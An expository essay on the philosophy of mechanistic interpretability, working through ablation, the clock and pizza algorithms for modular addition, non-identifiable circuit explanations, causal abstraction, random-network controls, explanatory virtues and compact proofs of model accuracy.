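| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
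| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Without h2, the network outputs the number of inputs that are on. Anyone who knows what the units do can predict this, but someone who knows only that the intact network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on cannot tell whether the damaged network will output 2, 1 or some other value when both are on.

h2 passes the other two experiments as well. Forcing it to 1 when only one input is on lowers the output from 1 to −1, and switching on a second input raises h2 from 0 to 1. The forced values, 0 and 1, are ones that h2 also takes in normal use, so the experiments match.

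h3 passes only one of them. Its activity is 5, 6 or 7 depending on how many inputs are on, so it does respond to the input, but blocking it changes nothing. Craver dealt with a similar case in brain imaging. Blood flow to parts of the brain increases while people perform a mental task, but people can still perform the task if researchers prevent the increase. The increase is therefore not part of the mechanism for the task.

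This also solves the problem of irrelevant premises in Hempel's account, such as John Jones's birth control pills, because an experimenter can see how much each unit matters. If the third unit's output weight were 0.001 instead of 0, ablating the unit would change the output by only 0.007 when both inputs are on, whereas ablating h2 changes the output by 2.

Intervening on the network also shows the direction of causation. Overwriting the output with a 5 has no effect on h1 or h2, just as painting a longer shadow on the ground doesn't make the flagpole taller. Churchland had left open how people tell a causal process from a mere sequence of events, and experiments like this are at least part of the answer.

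Baumgartner and Casini argue that the revised test turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation, which Craver originally wanted to avoid. This matters for the metaphysics of parts and wholes, but not to someone who wants to know what would happen if a unit were different. Their other objection matters more in practice. The test can show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but not that it doesn't. Craver and colleagues accept this and give the example of kidneys. Either kidney can keep the blood at the right concentration alone, so removing one has no effect, although both belong to the mechanism. A trained network may have spare parts too, so a researcher who ablates a unit and sees no change can't conclude that the unit is idle. In the case of h3, the weight of 0 shows that the unit is idle.

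### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out a mechanism that no one had designed. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, in this case 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

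They picked this task because of a puzzle called grokking. A network first memorises the sums in its training data and does badly on all others. After a long period in which nothing seems to happen, it starts to get the others right too.

The networks add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock with one hand of length 1, the height of the hand's tip above the centre is the cosine of the hand's angle from 12 o'clock, and the tip's distance to the right of the centre is the sine. These two numbers give the tip's position. The method computes 9 + 5 as follows.

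First, both numbers become angles, at 30 degrees per hour. Nine is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, because the hand points left. Five is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.

Next, find the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87

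A hand whose tip is 0.5 up and 0.87 to the right points to two o'clock. The method doesn't need to divide by 12, because the hours start over when the hand passes the top of the clock.

Finally, give every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c = cos(a + b − c)

The score for c is 1 if c points the same way as the combined angle and less otherwise. Two gets a score of 1, its neighbours one and three get 0.87, and eight, on the opposite side, gets −1. The network gives the answer with the highest score.

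A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the dial the neighbours would score 0.998. The networks increase the lead by using several clocks that run at different speeds and adding up the scores. On the 12-hour dial, the hand of a second clock might move 150 degrees for each hour. One and three would score −0.87 on that clock, so each would total 0, while two would total 2. The best wrong answers would be four and twelve, with 1 each, so the lead would grow from 0.13 to 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a later paper on the same task, reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks use between three and eight speeds.

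People can also say where in the network each step happens. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the first weights turn the numbers into cosines and sines, the middle of the network combines them, and the last weights do the scoring. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the idea of treating numbers as rotations from the way the network carries it out, which is to combine the numbers using trigonometry.

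Nanda and colleagues checked this by examining the weights and activations and by ablation. They removed particular speeds from the network's activity, rather than particular units as in an ordinary ablation. The two-speed clock shows what such an ablation should do. Without the second clock, two still scores higher than its neighbours, but only by 0.13. Without either clock, every answer scores 0, so the scores no longer favour any answer. Removing a speed that the network doesn't use should do no harm. The ablations supported the proposed mechanism.

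Knowing the mechanism also helped explain grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which components to look for, they could measure how strong the clocks were throughout training. The clocks grew steadily while the network still appeared to be only memorising, a change that could not be seen from the outputs alone. Performance on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been getting in the way.

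Other researchers then asked how far the finding extends. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied other operations that combine two things into a third, such as doing one reshuffling after another, and generalised the idea of composing rotations to cover them. By 2025, researchers knew that changing the training settings could lead networks to learn different circuits for the same sums, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind these circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model received the numbers as pictures and had to produce a picture of the answer.

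Modular addition is a favourable case because mathematicians already had a compact description of the method and could recognise it. There may be no compact description of how to tell dense breast tissue from normal tissue.

### Should interpretability look for mechanisms?

Kästner and Crook argue that once a network is complex enough, people should study it as biologists study an organism. Their main reason is safety. Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so people need to know how it works to anticipate what it will do with a new one. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked inside found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to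 its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

Kästner and Crook admit that research into a network's mechanisms takes a lot of time, money and skill, and may not be worth doing when little is at stake. They hope that findings about one network will carry over to others.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field partly by its search for mechanisms. Under this definition, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is about the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and could turn out to be false.

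They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. For on/off inputs, a one-line program that gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same is behaviourally faithful to the small network. But it never produces a count of 2 or an excess of 1, so it isn't explanatorily faithful, unlike the description in terms of counting and excess.

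Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would object to this wording. In their view, people explain a mechanism in nature by using diagrams, equations and other representations of it, and the mechanism itself explains nothing. The heart, for example, pumped blood long before anyone could explain how. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's wording seems better suited to the question of human understanding, since a network could contain all the structure Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind without anyone being able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves only conjecture that people can understand what such networks have learned.

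They also point out that an explanation of the network alone may not explain the whole system people usually deal with, in which the network may call on other programs or run many times before giving an answer.

Rabiza considers a more basic objection, that a neural network may not be a mechanism at all. Unlike a heart valve, h1 and h2 usually have no definite location. They are numbers that a computer calculates, perhaps one after the other on the same hardware. A strict mechanist might therefore say that a description of the network leaves out the real parts, which are made of silicon. Rabiza replies that the description is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately leaves out some physical detail. That detail rarely matters to the question being asked, though it would if, say, a self-driving car's processor were too slow to recognise a pedestrian in time.

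This seems right, and the ablation experiments support it. Overwriting the stored value of h2 with 0 on a running machine changes the output, whichever chip does the arithmetic. That seems enough for Páez to accept that h2 is a cause and not just a figure of speech.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree that the field is looking for mechanisms but think researchers have made two doubtful assumptions. One is that looking inside a network is an alternative to studying its behaviour. Biologists usually start from a carefully described behaviour, and odd failures are among the best clues to what produces it. The small network's output of 0 for inputs of 2 and 0 is such a clue, because it suggests that the network adds its inputs, even before anyone has looked at a hidden unit.

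The other assumption is that every network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and each description can be mechanistic. Williams and colleagues conclude that people should judge a division of a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. A division that is good for controlling a network's outputs may be less useful for detecting deception. Some divisions are still worse than others, because an ablation can show that a proposed part does nothing.

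### Do the parts of a network have separate jobs?

William Bechtel helped develop the mechanists' account, but he was also among the first to doubt that it would work for neural networks. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), he and Robert Richardson described decomposition and localisation as research strategies that sometimes fail. They doubted that the parts of neural networks have separate functions that anyone could name. If every unit contributes a little to everything the network does, taking it apart yields pieces that mean nothing on their own.

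A small change to the nine-number network shows how this can happen. Suppose h1 and h2 feed a second hidden layer with two units, p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2, and the output is 1.5q − 0.5p. For on/off inputs, the outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0. But p and q each mix the count with the excess. Ablating p gives 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and ablating q gives 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These results give no reason to assign p and q separate jobs.

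The network still contains the count, which is half the sum of p and q, and the excess, which is half their difference. Replacing both p and q with their average removes only the excess, and the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. Ablating h2 in the original network gives the same outputs. In activation space, the excess is now a direction diagonal to the axes for p and q, so a researcher who ablated only single units would never find it.

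Much recent work in interpretability relies on this idea. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that single units often have no clear role, so Bechtel and Richardson were largely right about single units. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts of a mechanism can be patterns spread over many units. The clocks in Nanda and colleagues' transformers fit this description, since the ablations removed clock speeds rather than units.

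Rabiza describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to find such patterns in a small language model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of a layer of 512 units as a combination of a few patterns from a large stock. This gave them more than 4,000 patterns, called features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who didn't know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Turning a feature up also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

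So some parts of some trained networks have jobs that people can name, but the evidence doesn't yet show that this is true of a whole large network. The curve circuit is one small piece of InceptionV1, and Nanda and colleagues' transformers only had to learn modular addition. The number of features found in the language model also depends on a setting that the researchers choose. When they allow more features, one feature may split into several narrower ones. This doesn't trouble Williams and colleagues, who never expected a single correct list, but it means that nobody can tell from a list of features alone how many jobs there are. Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree, which researchers have to settle for each network by trying to decompose it.

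A feature's name also leaves out part of what the feature does. The name "Hebrew text" describes when the feature is active, but people would also need to know what the later layers do with it. Turning the feature up to see what changes is only a start. Similarly, someone who knows that h2 comes on only when both inputs are on still couldn't say what it does to the output without knowing the weight of −2.

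## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues' ablations supported the clock mechanism, but removing clock speeds would also have harmed a network that used them to add by another method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported networks that seem to use these speeds to add by another method.

### Two ways to add on a dial

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to do addition modulo 59 instead of 113. Some were ordinary transformers, while others had their attention, the step that sets how much each part of the input draws on the others, fixed so that it treated both numbers alike. Both kinds of network got every sum right and placed the numbers around circles. But a typical network with fixed attention used the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, and did not seem to multiply cosines and sines as the clock method requires.

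On a 12-hour dial, nine plus five, eight plus six, and one plus one all come to two. The midpoint between nine and five lies towards seven o'clock, halfway from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between eight and six lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint for one plus one is one o'clock itself. All three midpoints lie on the straight line from one to seven, and every other answer has its own line. These lines cut the dial into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the older one the Clock.

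Ten and four also make two, but they lie opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. The scores show the same weakness. If a, b and c are the angles of the two numbers and a possible answer, then

Clock: score(c) = cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: score(c) = |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

The Clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it 0.87 for eight and six, 0.5 for nine and five, and 0 for ten and four. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings.

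One way to tell the methods apart is to check whether the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is near 0 if the gap accounts for most of the variation and near 1 if it accounts for little. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one. They also compared the effect of nudging the first number's position with the effect of nudging the second's. If only the halfway point matters, the two effects should be identical. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the other. When they kept just one circle of the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula accounted for 75 per cent, which might have seemed good enough to someone who had tested no other formula.

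Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the result. They downloaded the same two networks, grouped the hidden units by speed, and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, each group's activity formed the same flat disc that the halfway points form. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If this is right, Nanda and colleagues' account also needs correcting, because their networks had ordinary attention.

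*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both networks, at a more abstract level, as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by other numbers. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4.

None of this removes the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Part of the dispute is about whether such differences make two methods or two versions of one, which depends on how much detail we choose to include in a "method". But whether the ordinary network ever computes the combined angle as the Clock requires is a factual question that more experiments could answer.

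### Thousands of explanations for one network

A more troubling possibility is that a single network has several explanations that the usual tests can't distinguish. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data would allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

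They first found 85 circuits that still computed "exclusive or" perfectly after they had deleted the rest of the network. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They accepted a reading if they could divide the unit's activity into "high" and "low" so that it always agreed with the gate. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

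Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. Exclusive or can be written as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". There are 56 such formulas using only "and", "or", "not" and a few steps. The researchers tested two formulas by interchange, which means copying a value from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places in the network.

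The nine-number network shows how the interchange test works. Suppose h1 stands for "at least one input is on" and h2 for "both are on". Copying values between runs can produce six combinations:

| h1 | h2 | Network's output | "At least one, but not both" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

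If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the formula and "the count minus twice the excess" are both right every time, and the latter also predicts the exact output values. The other formula fails because the hidden units respond identically whichever single input is on, so nothing in the hidden layer could represent "the first without the second".

The two descriptions that pass do not conflict, because one is a coarser version of the other. Most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found do conflict, since they assign different functions to the same unit or place the same function in different parts of the network. Their total may overstate the disagreement, because it counts circuits that differ by a single connection separately. But the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two units to five,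 and no network had exactly one explanation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The evidence so far is mixed on whether large language models, which learn a great many tasks, also have fewer rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of units are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

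### When the matching does the work

The interchange test belongs to a more general theory, causal abstraction, which says when a simple model correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to answer an old philosophical question: what does it take for a physical system to carry out a computation? In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and others suggested that it is enough if someone can match the system's states to the computation's states so that one sequence follows the other. Critics replied that such matchings are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues require the matching to hold under interventions as well:

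τ(the network's states after intervention i) = the simple model's states after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω does the same for interventions. In the table above, τ translates an h1 value of 1 or 2 into "at least one", and ω translates the intervention that overwrites h1 with 2 into the one that makes "at least one" true.

In the strictest version of the theory, each variable in the simple model has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a pair of units represents whether two inputs are equal. This version is too strict for networks such as the variant whose units p and q each mix the count with the excess. Researchers therefore may redescribe a layer's activity in new coordinates before assigning variables to it, provided the redescription is reversible. Usually they allow only linear redescriptions,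 which add and subtract multiples of the units' activities. These are enough to recover the count and the excess from p and q.

The general definition does not require the redescription to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under a few conditions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. This makes the test nearly worthless for choosing between such algorithms. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

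The result is possible because, if every input produces its own pattern of activity, a flexible enough redescription can work like a code book. It can recover the input from the pattern, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and after an interchange return a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The redescription then contains the algorithm, so the network need not. This can't happen with the nine-number network, because its hidden layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks lose almost none.

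Sutter and colleagues also showed that people can find such matchings in practice. Their task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second. Using a flexible redescription, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights.

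Sutter and colleagues suggest returning to linear redescriptions when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. With linear redescriptions, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. This is encouraging, but they admit that they can't formally justify the restriction. There is also good evidence that some networks represent some things non-linearly, and a researcher who allowed only linear redescriptions would miss them.

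Testing on new inputs looks like a better safeguard, provided the inputs differ in a relevant way from those used to fit the redescription. The flexible matching held up on new sentences with familiar names, but it broke down when the names were new as well.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

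*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Saliency maps can go on looking sensible after someone has replaced a network's weights with random ones, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in transformers that nobody has trained. The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculate

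p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + the number of random copies).

With 20 copies, none of which does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activity. The network here is BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The words going into a network already carry much information, and much of it survives passing through random layers. A successful probe may therefore reveal nothing that the network has learned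 to compute.

A random control can show that a method finds structure everywhere, but researchers can't use it to choose between two explanations that both do better than the control. *The Dead Salmons* calls the control a low bar for this reason. It proposes more broadly that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should say in advance which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

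A small example in the paper shows how interventions can rule out candidate mechanisms. An input X is copied to two units, A and B, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B and a circuit with both all predict the correct output for every input. But if A is forced on while X is off, the output comes on, whereas the circuit with only B predicts that it will stay off. Forcing B on instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

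### Living with several explanations

Perhaps it does no harm for a network to have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider this possibility and note that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network could use any explanation that makes both possible.

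The reply works well when the explanations answer different questions, as in Williams and colleagues' example of organs, cells and molecules, but less well for the exclusive-or network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the kind of explanation the same. If one researcher says a unit computes "and" and another says the same unit computes "or", they can't both be right about what it contributes, even if both predict the outputs.

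*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, comparing whole families of circuits that carry out the same interpretation. This makes sense if the members of a family differ only in their wiring, like copies of a program on different computers. It can't reconcile interpretations that describe different steps.

### Choosing by virtue

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one that ties the most facts together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to make such choices explicitly. They mention that *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later paper by Stander and colleagues gave seemingly valid explanations of the same network, with mechanisms that contradict each other.

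Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and distinguish it from a property that researchers merely happen to value. Their list draws on Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Hempel. Besides accuracy, it includes:

- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
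- Unification, the degree to which an explanation connects separate observations.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity.
- Fruitfulness, or success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made.
- Lawfulness, meaning that the explanation appeals to general principles.

Their measure of how well an explanation connects the data compares two figures: the probability the explanation gives to all the observations jointly, and the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately. Suppose someone explains the four-row table by saying that the network has a 1/2 probability of computing exclusive or and a 1/2 probability of computing its exact opposite. Each row alone has a probability of 1/2, so the product for four rows is 1/16. But the whole table has a probability of 1/2, eight times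 as much, because knowing one row determines the others. If the explanation were that each output is a coin toss, the two figures would be equal, which means the explanation doesn't connect the rows. By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations are usually accurate and testable but do poorly on unification and lawfulness.

Fruitfulness is clearly a reason to believe an explanation, since an explanation that predicts new data has passed a test it could have failed. Simplicity is a more doubtful reason. In the example with units A and B, the two simplest circuits that fit the intact network each leave out half of what is there, and only the largest circuit fits the results of the interventions. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer A over B, because they are exactly alike. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that preferring smaller circuits left more than one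 explanation, and they ask why one extra unit should count against an otherwise good candidate.

Simplicity would be evidence if training tended to produce simple mechanisms. Sometimes it seems to, as when Nanda and colleagues' networks lost their memorised answers. But Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network kept three extra circles that hardly affected its answers. Researchers can investigate how far training favours simple mechanisms, but until they know more, simplicity seems more useful for choosing which explanation to test first than for deciding which to believe. Trying the inputs 2 and 0 was enough to decide between "exclusive or" and the tent, so nobody had to compare their virtues.

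### Is mechanism more objective than recognition?

For Churchland, whether an explanation is correct depends partly on which alternatives a person has. The mechanists offer a somewhat firmer standard, because they can test an explanation by experiment, which recognition alone does not allow. Ablating h2 has the same effect whatever prototypes the researcher has, and an explanation that predicts a different effect is wrong.

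Whether an explanation passes depends on which interventions people try, which matchings they permit and how closely the outputs have to agree. Once they have settled these things, the result is a matter of fact. But many explanations may still pass, and someone who believes that a network has one true mechanism needs evidence that rules out the others. So experiments on mechanisms give objective grounds for rejecting an explanation, but much weaker grounds for saying that an explanation that passes is the only correct one.

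A researcher who chooses among the surviving candidates by simplicity is close to Churchland's position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of a description relative to a background theory, so "exclusive or" is a short description for a logician and a long one for someone who needs the truth table spelled out. The list of candidates also depends on what people have thought of. Before 2023, a researcher studying a Pizza network would probably have had only the Clock to compare it with.

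## Can the length of a proof measure understanding?

Researchers can also compare explanations of a network by how much each one helps them prove. Under this proposal, a person understands a network to the extent that they can prove a lot about its behaviour with a short argument. This revives a stricter form of Hempel's idea that explaining something means deducing it. Hempel set no limit on the length of a deduction, so computing a network's outputs one at a time from its weights was as good as any other. Under the new proposal, that is the worst kind of deduction, because it takes the most work and requires no insight into the network.

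### A proof in two cases

Suppose the inputs to the small network can be any numbers from 0 upwards, and someone wants to know whether its output can ever exceed 1. Checking inputs one by one would never end. But the two sides of the tent-shaped graph give a proof in two cases, where s is the sum of the inputs:

- If s is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and the output is s, which is at most 1.
- If s is above 1, then h2 is s − 1 and the output is 2 − s, which is below 1.

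The proof is short because it uses two facts about how the network works: the output depends only on the sum, and h2 comes on only when the sum passes 1. The bound is as tight as possible, since the output reaches 1 when s is 1.

Someone who understood less could still prove a valid but loose bound on the output. If each input lies between 0 and 1, then h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at least 0, so the output is at most 2. This bound is loose because it combines the highest value of h1 with the lowest value of h2, and no input produces both.

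The proposal also helps with irrelevant parts, which caused trouble for Hempel. In the version with a third hidden unit whose output weight is 0.001, that unit adds at most 0.007 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the output never exceeds 1.007, slightly above the true maximum of 1.006. If that bound is close enough, the proof needs only one line to cover the unit.

### The largest of four numbers

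Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or nearly 17 million, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 37, 40, 25, the 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 37, so the network outputs 40.

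To turn this explanation into proofs, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and return a percentage. For each program, they gave an argument that, whatever the weights, the network's true accuracy can't be lower than that percentage. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 per cent is valid and very short, but useless. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far more operations.

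They devised 102 strategies. These four show the trade-off, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Run only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

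The simplified sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (the network gives its answer from the last position) and one other. The simplified versions of 10, 37, 40, 25 include 10, 10, 40, 25 and 37, 37, 40, 25. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this kind gets all the simplified versions of a sequence right, it also gets the original right. Checking only the simplified sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

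The shorter strategies don't even check every trio of numbers. They rely on the whole account of attention and copying, which describes the networks only approximately, so the guarantees are weaker. The refinement in the table splits some quantities into an average and a small remainder. Without it, the program combines worst cases that can't occur together, as in the loose proof about h1 and h2.

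The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a strategy leaves unexplained, counted as the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network completely if the strategy is right about its structure. Running every sequence explains nothing, so it leaves 64 scores, one for each possible answer, for each of 17 million sequences. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that short proofs need understanding. But the measure is crude, since the last two strategies have about the same length and number of unexplained values, yet one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other.

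### Why small errors make proofs long

A network's attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights together. In the result, the pattern "the larger the number, the more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so a proof can replace the result with this pattern and lose little. An even shorter proof would simplify each of the four tables before multiplying them. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They knew of no reason why the four small errors couldn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume that they did.

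The same thing would happen in a network with a thousand minor units, each able to shift the output by up to 0.007 in either direction. Someone who knew nothing else about these units could prove only that together they shift the output by no more than 7. If their effects were unrelated, the total shift would typically be about 0.2 or less.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up. If so, a person could know everything of interest about how a network works and still be unable to prove much about it. A short proof with a tight bound would then be good evidence that someone understands the network, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that they don't.

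### Testing rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to judge the conflicting explanations in *A Toy Model of Universality* and in the work of Stander and colleagues. They trained 100 networks to combine two reshufflings of five items into one. Five items can be reshuffled in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 pairs. They found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and proposed a third explanation that accounts for what each team had observed.

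Their program builds an idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, a single run of this network gives the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer for every pair. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 5 and these differences could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the real network might be wrong, so the program counts the pair as wrong.

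Checking every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the new program took 0.75. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks but almost nothing for about half. A program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their own proof had failed and found that the new explanation didn't fit many of them, which they had not realised before.

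Experiments had been less discriminating. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew did not fit Stander's explanation, and still got results in the same direction as the original study. But they don't treat a failed proof as a refutation, because someone has to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they admit they may have been too pessimistic when they did this for Stander's.

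People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds a single set of features for many layers at once. The proposed proof goes through the network layer by layer, comparing the real activity with what the features predict:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

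K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound grows from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15 over four layers. Much of the error each layer adds arises because several features affect the same unit at once. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for some individual layers but not for the whole model. Retraining the crosscoder so that one feature dominates each unit reduces this interaction between features, but not yet enough to give a meaningful bound for the whole model.

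### Estimates without proof

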